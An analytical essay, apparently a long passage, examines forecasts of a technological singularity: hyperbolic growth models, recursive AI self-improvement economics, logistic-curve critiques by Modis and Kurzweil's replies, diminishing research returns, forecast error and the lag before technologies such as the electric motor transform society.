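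The growth rate of world population departed from the formula long before the total did. It peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and then declined, whereas the formula requires 2 percent in 1977, 5 percent in 2007 and ever higher rates after that. Kendiukhov puts the end of the hyperbolic trend at about 1970. Women had about five children each in the early 1960s and now have a little over two. Fewer children were dying, more girls went to school, more women worked for wages, and contraception became widely available, so couples chose smaller families. In 1975 the total was still ahead of the doomsday schedule, although the feedback behind the schedule was already failing.

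Von Foerster and his colleagues gave their date a margin of error of five and a half years either way. That margin describes how precisely the data determined the curve, assuming population would keep following it. With two thousand years of data, they had measured the exponent far better than anyone has measured it for AI, but the date was still worthless because population growth stopped following the equation.

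Kendiukhov quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who regard a mathematical singularity as an idealisation that foreshadows an abrupt change of regime. On this reading, the 1960 forecast partly succeeded, since human reproduction did change greatly. But the change was a slowdown, and it came more than half a century before the forecast date. Since the population could not become infinite, the formula showed that the trend would break before November 2026, but not what would replace it.

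### From more people to more machines

In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that almost nothing in nature or human life grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that the population growth rate had risen from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 percent. He conceded that such growth cannot go on for ever, but thought that most people would call it a singularity if economic growth rose from today's rates to 10 or 100 percent a year.

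The economist Michael Kremer had explained the long acceleration in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which covers the period from one million BC to 1990. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, so doubling the population should double the growth rate of technology. Before the industrial era, better technology mostly fed more people instead of making each person richer. When population keeps pace with technology, its growth rate is proportional to its size, and r is 2.

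Kremer tested this on regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the largest of them, Eurasia with Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. His theory predicts this order, but with so few regions, other differences between them could explain it. His model also allows for people having fewer children once they become rich enough, which is why better technology stopped leading to more people in the twentieth century.

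AI could close the loop again, because companies can copy a machine researcher. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how recent economic models do this. They begin with a standard equation for technical progress,

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

A is now the computational efficiency of AI systems, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β, which is positive, represents ideas becoming harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

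Once machines can do the research, the amount of labour equals the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it: L = CA. Substituting this into the equation and holding C fixed gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

The exponent r is now 1 + λ − β, so efficiency reaches infinity in finite time if λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.6. Then r is 1.2 if β is 0.4, 1.1 if β is 0.5, and exactly 1 if β is 0.6. In the earlier table, efficiency reached infinity in ten years in the first case, twenty years in the second, and never in the third. To fix a date, a forecaster would have to know how much harder ideas become, and how much parallel researchers get in one another's way, to within a few hundredths.

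Ord adds that this is a model of a labour explosion, since A measures how efficiently AI thinks, not the quality of its thinking. Machines might also make their successors more intelligent, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound on what could happen.

### How long does each round take?

Even the choice between exponential growth and a singularity comes partly from the form of the equation. Ord replaces kA^r with any positive function f(A). The time to reach infinity is then the integral of dA/f(A) from the starting level upwards, and a singularity occurs only if that integral is finite, which he calls the blow-up condition. The function A log A fails this condition, so it produces no singularity, even though capability's percentage growth rate rises without limit. Capability instead grows as a double exponential, the form that Kurzweil prefers.

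In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil objected to a true singularity, arguing that a finite world could hardly produce infinite knowledge. Ord thinks double exponential growth would arise if, for example, each AI researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the number of researchers. He considers it a narrow possibility between exponential growth and a singularity in the continuous equation, since a slight change in the function produces one or the other.

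Growth can be faster than exponential without producing a singularity if the model includes the time that machines need to build their successors. In a differential equation, every tiny gain speeds up the next one immediately. Real AI systems improve in rounds, because engineers or machines must design and train a new system before they can use it for the next design. With f(A) = A² and a starting level of 2, the continuous equation reaches infinity after half a year. If each round instead takes a year and adds A² to the current level, capability rises from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after four years. This is far faster than exponential, but there is no singularity, however much each round adds, because only a finite number of rounds can take place before any date and each adds a finite amount.

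Ord calls the duration of one trip around the loop the "generation time". He proves that a singularity requires capability to grow without limit over the rounds, and generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. Whether a singularity occurs depends almost entirely on how quickly the generation times shrink. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n of a year. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on has no limit, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the sum is finite, and a singularity follows even if that round adds only 1/n to A.

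In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the field of AI, described a case that meets both conditions. Suppose AI systems do the work that doubles the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Making a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines would take decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. A system can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that is such a small part of AI research that he expects the gains to run out quickly.

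A minimum generation time removes the singularity from Solomonoff's example but does not make the result harmless. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five doublings take 46.5 months and make the machines 32 times as fast. Their speed then doubles every month, which multiplies it by 4,096 each year. It no longer becomes infinite at month 48, as it did in the original formula, but that date is still close to when growth reaches its fastest rate. This is the best defence of such models. Ord likewise argues that a hyperbola may describe a short period and a very large range of capabilities before it fails. He expects exponential growth at human speed, then a period of rising growth rates, then a much faster exponential that eventually levels off.

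His paper is less useful for predicting the date from current measurements. If a measure of intelligence grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, and continued in this way, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never reach infinity, though many people would infer a hyperbola from those figures. A singularity depends on all the later rounds, so measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor exclude one. Ord also warns against taking comfort from this, because AI that merely made research ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year without changing the basic shape of the curve.

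### The scale for intelligence

All these equations also assume that A can be measured. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) pointed out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth in intelligence depends entirely on the scale, because the same growth is linear on a logarithmic scale. Intelligence has no natural unit that would decide between the two scales.

Felten worked through this problem for chess in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent of the points. Computers had gained about 50 Elo points a year for decades, which is linear growth. Felten defined another scale, ExpElo, as the exponential of the Elo rating. It predicts the same results, but the same programs improved exponentially on it. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted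 it before the argument about AI began, and because the United States federation divides players into classes that each span the same number of Elo points.

Ord, by contrast, considers strength the fundamental scale. Elo is the logarithm of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A program that gains 50 Elo points a year therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent by about a third every year. A critic who calls this progress linear and an enthusiast who calls it exponential are describing the same facts on different scales. Perfect play limits progress on either scale. Felten put that limit at around 3,600 Elo points, when the best programs stood at 3,400 to 3,500.

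The scale also affects the exponent r. Suppose one laboratory measures A and finds r = 1.2 and k = 0.5, while another measures B = A². Since dB/dt = 2A · dA/dt, the second laboratory finds r = 1.1 and k = 1. The laboratories disagree about the strength of the feedback, but both calculate a singularity in ten years. Ord shows more generally that if two measures can only grow without limit together, either both have a singularity at the same time or neither has one. For example, if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, its logarithm becomes infinite at the same date.

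A singularity in one measure of progress can disappear when the same progress is plotted using a measure that has a ceiling. A system that is right 99 percent of the time makes an average of one mistake in 100 tasks. At 99.9 percent it makes one in 1,000, and at 100 percent its average run without a mistake is infinite. A plot of the average run length therefore becomes vertical as accuracy approaches 100 percent, while a plot of accuracy simply reaches 100.

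Ord applies this to the time horizon published by METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. It could become infinite because a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, even if that system was still poor at learning new skills. So if these figures really did follow a hyperbola, a forecaster could date the point at which the time horizon becomes infinite, but would still need to show that anything outside the test would change at that point.

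### Is the feedback strong enough now?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimated whether the loop already sustains itself, meaning that AI would make AI progress accelerate even if companies added no more staff or computers. This is equivalent to r exceeding 1 at the current level of capability. Good wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" come, but in the 2026 paper's models it depends on the strength of the feedback, regardless of how much of the research AI does.

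Their estimate follows one improvement around the loop:

1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, where efficiency means how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. They therefore assume that 1 percent more research effort eventually brings 1 percent more efficiency.
2. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. A 1 percent gain in efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points.
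3. The better model makes research more productive. If one whole point on the index adds 15 percent to research effort, then 0.065 points add about 1 percent, and the loop reproduces the improvement that started it.

The threshold is therefore 15 percent per point. To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said the company's Claude models had made them four times as productive. Anthropic published the survey in the system card, or technical report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, each improvement would lead to about 0.6 of a further one, and the chain would die out.

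The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Engineers were judging their own productivity, and research also depends on computers that AI does not make faster. In a survey by METR, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that gain is only 2 to 4 percent per point.

Two other adjustments point the opposite way. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, it would be 17 percent per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, since one estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that number lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which would mean the loop already sustains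 itself. Research effort may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. Current figures therefore lie on both sides of the threshold, and near it a small error in r changes the date from decades away to never.

Other evidence shows that the use of AI for research is increasing rapidly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote all their own code until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and by 2025 had agents that could write and edit entire files. Cunningham and colleagues, citing the same source, report that each engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about how to proceed in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the researchers in 64 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for models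 released in 2025.

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) highlighted a chart in a later OpenAI report showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

These figures come from companies that sell the models, and most of them measure inputs to research, such as lines of code and dollars spent on computing. A researcher who spends $600 a day on agents does not necessarily discover more. METR has tried to measure results with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reported that contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and that METR estimated each further 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours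 of human work. METR then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. AI agents had so far made only small contributions.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that quickly picks the apples it can reach but leaves the rest for people. Cunningham and colleagues show how the same limit could make an acceleration temporary. If two parts of training cost the same and AI can improve only one of them, reducing the cost of that part to zero only halves the total. A loop that passes the threshold this year could therefore fall below it again, which is why Ord distrusts local measurements.

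In METR (2026), two of the paper's economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better data would narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for what AI companies spend on running models for their own research. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times.

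## Can anyone tell when exponential growth will stop?

A forecaster who extends a trend to a threshold assumes that the trend will last that long. Critics object that nothing in a finite world grows exponentially forever, so the trend must be the early part of a logistic curve. Kurzweil agrees that growth will stop eventually, but he expects this to happen long after the singularity. The dispute is therefore about when growth will stop, and it depends on whether anyone can identify the limit before growth gets close to it.

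### How late a ceiling shows

A logistic curve with ceiling K, initial growth rate r and midpoint t₀ has the formula

x = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

Long before the midpoint, it almost coincides with the exponential E = K · e^(r(t − t₀)). Write u for e^(r(t − t₀)). Then x = Ku/(1 + u) and E = Ku, so

x/E = 1/(1 + u) = 1 − x/K.

The percentage by which a logistic curve falls below its early exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. It is 1 percent below the exponential at 1 percent of the ceiling, 10 percent below at 10 percent, and 50 percent below at the midpoint. Its percentage growth rate falls from its initial value by the same proportions.

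A 10 percent shortfall is easy to miss, because a quantity that doubles every two years is then less than four months late. Just over six years later, it reaches the midpoint, where it is a full doubling, or two years, behind.

The next table compares two logistic curves that start along the same exponential but have different ceilings.

| Value of the early exponential | Curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | Curve with a ceiling of 10,000 |
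|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 91 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 909 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 990 | 9,091 |

When the exponential reaches 100, the curves are only about 8 percent apart, a difference that noise in a historical series can easily hide. Yet one quantity will grow another elevenfold and the other about a hundredfold.

The task is harder with real data because nobody knows the early exponential in advance. Analysts have to estimate it from the same data they are checking for a slowdown, so the fitted curve hides part of the slowdown. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, gives the example of cumulative US oil production. An exponential fits the record from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic curve does, although cumulative production had reached about 20 percent of the logistic curve's ceiling by 1951.

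Modis also reports simulations in which a ceiling estimated from the early part of a curve could be wrong by up to 75 percent in either direction. Even that range may be too narrow, because the estimate also depends on which years the analyst includes. When he fitted a logistic curve to world population since the time of Christ, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people. His fit to the figures since 1950 (Modis 2025, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*) gives 9 billion people in 2040, with growth already tapering off.

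The method has had successes. Modis fitted a curve to American AIDS deaths up to 1988, when some people feared for humanity's survival, and projected that they would level off at 2.3 percent of all deaths. They did by about 1995.

### Is only tenfold growth left?

Modis used the logistic curve to argue that the trends behind the singularity have little growth left. He acknowledges that an exponential has no knee, but for the sake of argument he defines one as the moment when growth that still looks exponential begins to affect society seriously. He places that moment between 10 and 13 percent of the ceiling. Past 13 percent, the exponential would be at least 15 percent above the S-curve, and people would notice. Below 10 percent, he thinks, a process is too small to matter much, like a tree seedling that a rabbit can still eat. He concludes in *There Will Be No Singularity* that a trend at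 its knee can grow only another seven- to tenfold, though his historical examples extend this to fourteenfold.

The mathematics supports only half of this argument, the lower limit on future growth. If nobody can see a bend yet, the process is probably below 13 percent of its ceiling, so at least sevenfold growth remains. The upper limit comes entirely from the seedling analogy. The logistic equation allows a technology to change society at a thousandth or a billionth of its ceiling. Kurzweil, who has estimated the physical limits of computing, thinks that computers can still improve trillions of times over. If so, they changed offices and telephone networks at a tiny fraction of their ceiling.

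Computer chips offer a partial test. In 2012 Modis expected three more generations of Intel processors, with transistors per chip increasing less than eightfold before growth levelled off in the late 2020s. Nvidia reports that its largest graphics chip had 7.1 billion transistors in 2012 and 80 billion in 2022, an elevenfold increase. These are not the chips Modis plotted, but they faced the same manufacturing limits. Doubling every two years would have produced a 32-fold increase, so he was right that growth would slow but underestimated how far it would go.

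### The missing milestones

Modis has also tested the singularity against the historical milestones that Kurzweil borrowed for his "Countdown to Singularity" chart. He assumes that the milestones are equally important, and defines importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The change is then inversely proportional to the gap, so a milestone followed by the next one after 50 years brings twice as much change as one followed after 100.

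He fitted both an exponential and a bell-shaped curve, the rate of growth of a logistic, to 28 milestones from the big bang to the internet. The two fitted about equally well, except that the exponential overshot the last point. But they implied very different futures:

| Next milestones | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
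| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis checked these dates for a talk in Prague in September 2021. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) reports that the exponential fit had predicted five milestones by then and that none had occurred. He counted many small advances since the 1990s, but nothing comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

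The missing milestones are good evidence against the curve Modis extended. But that curve is hyperbolic in calendar time, and Modis calculated that it would reach infinite change by about 2023. Kurzweil had already said that nobody should extend the chart this way. The missing milestones therefore do not count against Kurzweil's forecast of steady exponential growth in computing.

The logistic fit also mistimed a milestone. In 2025 Modis accepted AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic fit had predicted and fourteen years later than the exponential fit had. He refitted the logistic curve using only data from human history and added events from new sources, including a list of 25 from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. The new curve peaks around the present and puts the next great milestone in 2050–2052.

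The bend in the new curve depends on very few numbers. By his own account, the trend is purely exponential until the Renaissance. After that, the gaps between his milestones are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and he uses these five gaps to estimate a curve with three adjustable constants. The last gap ends with the arrival of AI. Dating that arrival to 2012, when a neural network won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin, would shorten the gap to 17 years, raise the last value on the curve by about 65 percent, and make the levelling off much harder to see.

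Modis argues that the importance of AI and the internet was obvious at once, so nobody is likely to have overlooked a recent milestone. Yet he did not count AI as a milestone in 2021, when programs could already beat the best Go players and write passable prose. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) is more cautious, calling the milestone method a heuristic and leaving open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

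### Can one S-curve follow another?

In a reply printed in the same book as Modis's chapter, Kurzweil complained that Modis had presented Kurzweil's own point about S-curves as an objection to him. He wrote that his law of accelerating returns already allows for a succession of S-curves and applies only to the basic measures of information technology. Modis had used car accidents, AIDS deaths and national income as examples, and Kurzweil answered that these are not information technologies. He added that even the number of transistors on a chip measures only one approach to computing. He wanted critics to examine calculations per second per constant dollar instead.

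He also denied that his forecast depended on hardware alone. He cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a further factor of 43,000.

Modis accepts that S-curves follow one another. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italians built their railways in three. But he says that slow periods separate the waves, and that a larger S-curve encloses the whole series and also levels off eventually. In his model, the waves lengthen towards the middle of the larger curve and shorten again as it nears its ceiling. He therefore took the shorter lives of Windows versions after Windows XP as a sign that the technology was between 69 and 80 percent exhausted.

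Kurzweil would take shorter intervals between technologies as a sign of acceleration. Modis's own table cannot rule out this interpretation, because it gives waves the same relative length at 20 percent of the ceiling as at 80 percent. An analyst has to know whether the longest wave has passed to tell these two stages apart.

Kurzweil chose his measure in advance, so critics can check it. It has held up well over a century, though not as well as he claimed. He wrote in his reply that the growth of price-performance was speeding up, but the doubling time he published in 2024 was longer than the one from 2001. His theory also depends on a new approach being ready whenever an old one runs out, and four past successes are too few to establish a law.

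### What happened to internet use?

In 2005 Modis applied his method to the spread of the internet. He concluded that use had already reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72 percent of the population, and would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union. Elsewhere it would climb to 33 percent and pause. He thought another wave might follow once poorer countries had built the necessary infrastructure, but expected about a decade of slow growth first.

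*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) puts American internet use at about 92 percent and still rising. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 68 percent of the world's people were online in 2024. Even if everyone in the United States and the European Union was online, well over half of the people elsewhere must have been too.

This was an easy case for an S-curve because a share of the population cannot exceed 100 percent. Kurzweil himself said that the number of users was obviously going to saturate. Modis used the right kind of curve but still set the ceiling about twenty percentage points too low for the United States. Nobody has a comparably helpful limit for computing power or machine intelligence.

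Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, use this failure to support a broader argument that "transformationalists", who think AI will transform society, and "skeptics", who disagree, differ mainly in their philosophy of history. Transformationalists assume that past acceleration reveals a lasting pattern. Modis assumes that growth under competition has a natural limit, and fits logistic curves to subjects ranging from rabbits to the history of the universe. Fisher and Severini say that both assume what their curves are meant to explain. A logistic curve can describe how a technology spreads, but it doesn't account for the inventions that start new curves.

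They reduce the possible futures to three: stagnation if obstacles to innovation multiply faster than innovations, steady growth if the two multiply at the same rate, and a singularity if obstacles multiply more slowly.

Their thesis fits the disagreement between Kurzweil and Modis well, since they drew opposite conclusions from the same milestones. But it goes too far if it means that evidence cannot help. Economists have measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving, and their results bear directly on which of the three futures is more likely.

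### Do discoveries get harder?

*The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves, gives a reason to expect such obstacles. They argued that the singularity requires software as well as fast computers, and that programmers could not write that software without a detailed scientific understanding of human thought. They said a "complexity brake" slows progress towards that understanding, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and elaborate theories they need to go further. They thought evolution had refined each structure in the brain separately, so understanding one would help only a little with the next. They expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

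Kurzweil replied within days in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. Allen had pointed out that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil compared it to the laws of thermodynamics, which predict how a gas behaves even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He also repeated his argument from the genome, which is far too small to hold a separate design for every circuit in the brain.

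The genome argument undermines the claim that every circuit has its own design, but the comparison with gases is weaker. Physicists trust the gas laws because a gas contains an enormous number of molecules and experiments on it can be repeated, whereas the history of computing has happened once and includes only a handful of major changes of approach.

Events since 2011 have not gone quite as either side expected. Neuroscience may well be subject to a complexity brake, but AI companies made progress without first working out how the brain thinks. They trained the systems of the 2020s on huge collections of text and images.

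The best measurements of diminishing returns come from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of some useful output divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. If ideas were as easy to find as ever, a constant number of researchers would keep a technology improving at a constant percentage rate.

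"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) found that sustaining exponential growth takes more and more researchers. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell for crop yields and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, halving about every 13 years. National productivity is a crude measure of ideas, so the separate studies of chips, crops and medicines are important support for the finding.

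Fisher and Severini contrast this halving with the doubling that transformationalists expect. But Kurzweil predicts that technology will double, not research productivity, and chips kept doubling on schedule even as the productivity of chip research fell sharply, because companies hired more researchers. Exponential growth can therefore continue while becoming steadily more expensive to maintain, which is one more reason why the curve itself gives little warning of a slowdown.

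A ceiling on technology does not follow from ideas becoming harder to find, either. If research productivity falls as technology advances, currently by 5.3 percent a year, and the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate of technology would halve in about 19 years and fall to a quarter of its present level after about 57. Technology would still improve without limit, but ever more slowly. An analyst who fitted a logistic curve to this slowdown would wrongly infer a ceiling.

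Thorstad applies the idea of diminishing returns to the intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He thinks claims of such rapid and prolonged growth need unusually strong evidence. He argues that new ideas get harder to find and that extra computing power brings modest gains. He also points to bottlenecks. One slow step, such as an experiment that takes months, can hold up an otherwise fast process, and computers need energy, materials and factories.

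David Chalmers, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, had tried to answer the objection in *The Singularity* (2010). He thought that a 10 percent gain in the ability to design intelligent systems would probably lead to a gain of more than 10 percent in the next generation. He pointed out that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, but the difference in what they designed is huge. But the explosion depends on returns staying high over many rounds of improvement, and one comparison between people cannot show that they would.

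A better reply to Thorstad is that machine researchers could multiply fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find, as they do in some economic models of recursive self-improvement. His point about modest gains also depends on how intelligence is measured. Neither reply answers the argument about bottlenecks, since more researchers do not help much if they are all waiting for the same factory. Thorstad's reasons put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, but they do not show when progress must slow.

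### Forecasts with an honest margin of error

In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond asked how wrong trend forecasts usually are, rather than trying to predict where exponential growth would end. They collected the historical costs of 53 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and solar panels. Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so each year the cost changes by an average percentage plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. For each past date, they forecast later costs using only the data available at that date, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

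In the simplest version of the model, the typical error τ years ahead is

σ√(τ + τ²/m),

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The term τ comes from future shocks. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend, which the forecaster repeats every year. For short horizons the error therefore grows with the square root of time, and for long ones it grows almost in proportion to time. Real shocks tend to carry over into the next year, and Farmer and Lafond added a correction that widens the range further.

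As an illustration, take a technology whose cost falls by about 10 percent a year, with yearly shocks of 15 percent and 20 years of data. The simple formula gives these errors:

| Years ahead | Typical error in the cost | The same error as years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a factor of 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | a factor of 1.8 | 6 |
| 20 | a factor of 2.6 | 9 |
| 40 | a factor of 5.2 | 16 |

About a third of forecasts miss by more than the typical error. Someone who used this trend in 2005 to forecast when the cost would reach a certain level, and got 2045, should therefore have allowed for an error of sixteen years or more in either direction.

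When Farmer and Lafond pooled all the technologies, the errors of their past forecasts agreed well with the model. This is useful evidence against the stronger forms of both positions, because the forecasts should have failed more often than the model predicted if technologies regularly hit ceilings without warning, and less often if progress followed a precise law. But the tests covered only technologies that people had thought worth tracking and whose costs had clearly fallen, over horizons of up to about 20 years, so a 40-year forecast goes well beyond this evidence.

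### Has AI progress begun to slow?

By late 2026, the main measures of AI ability showed no clear change in the rate of progress. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI put the average since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The difference is too small to show that progress sped up, but if progress had slowed, the recent figure should have been below the average.

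METR's time horizon, measured at 50 percent reliability, rose even faster. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put GPT-5 at 214 minutes, and by the spring METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In January METR calculated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. But it later corrected recent values downwards by up to 20 percent, and other analysts have since estimated a doubling time of about four months.

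METR can no longer say much about the newest models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its collection has too few tasks that long. This shortage could make published results level off near 16 hours, which would look like the top of an S-curve even if the models were still improving.

Some researchers nevertheless think they have identified when growth in AI begins to slow. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, model the history of AI as a sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of research since the 1950s. They fitted the model to the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. According to the fit, the current wave, which began with deep learning, grew fastest in about 2024 and will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless researchers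 make a fundamental breakthrough. A separate fit to the number of AI papers posted online gave a similar date for the fastest growth.

Both peaks come after the data end, so the researchers inferred the declining half of the wave from the symmetry of the logistic curve. They also counted systems and papers, which measures activity in the field but not what the systems can do, and a few very capable models could change more than hundreds of minor ones.

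Their comparison with other formulas is less decisive than they suggest. A single exponential fitted the seventy-year record badly, as one would expect of a field that has had two long slumps. But the runner-up for the total number of systems was a log-periodic power law, a formula that physicists have used to study financial bubbles and whose growth rate becomes infinite at a finite date. On a standard score that penalises extra constants, where lower is better, the sum of logistic curves got 168.55 and the power law 168.88. Statisticians regard so small a difference as negligible, so a curve that levels off and one that runs up to a singularity described the field's overall record almost equally well. The sum of logistics did much better on systems from universities.

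The forecast has also been hard to test so far. In the autumn of 2026, the number of new systems a year on the fitted curve would be only about 6 percent below its peak. It would be about 30 percent below by 2030 and 70 percent below by 2035. Steady gains on Epoch's index therefore do not refute the forecast by Jin and colleagues, and a somewhat slower year would not have confirmed it. Even a steep fall in the 2030s would not fully settle the question, because they expect a new wave to begin before the present one is over, and their model cannot predict when.

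## How long after a machine can do something does society change?

A forecaster can be right about the year in which machines reach a certain ability and still be wrong about when people's lives change. Firms and households have to buy the machines, learn to use them and often rearrange their work around them. In the simplest case,

date of the transformation = date of the capability + lag.

A shorter doubling time for computing brings forward the date when a machine can do something, but does not necessarily shorten the lag before society changes. Historians have studied this lag most closely for the electric motor, which took about forty years to change American manufacturing.

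### The electric motor

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the Stanford economic historian David (1990) tried to explain why computers had spread through American business without a visible rise in productivity. He pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have said electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

Manufacturers began driving machines with electric motors in about 1883, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* David found that in 1899 motors still made up less than 5 percent of American factories' capacity to drive machinery, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly another two decades to reach 50 percent.

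The delay had much to do with how factories were built. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that turned a steel shaft running the length of the building, and belts connected the shaft to the machines. According to the History News Network's summary of David's argument, owners therefore built factories with many floors stacked around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Many early users of electricity replaced the steam engine with a large motor but kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel, but the work changed little.

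The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. A manager could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, spread them over a single floor, and stop one without stopping the others. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces this change from 1880 to 1930 and concludes that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output manufacturers got from each worker and each unit of capital. But an owner had to put up a new building to get the full benefit, and few wanted to scrap a steam-powered factory that still made money. Young industries that were building their first plants electrified sooner.

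Productivity eventually rose quickly. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) date the acceleration in American manufacturing to the years after the First World War and attribute it to the new kind of factory. David calculated that annual productivity growth in manufacturing was about five percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and that the spread of motors could statistically account for about half of that increase.

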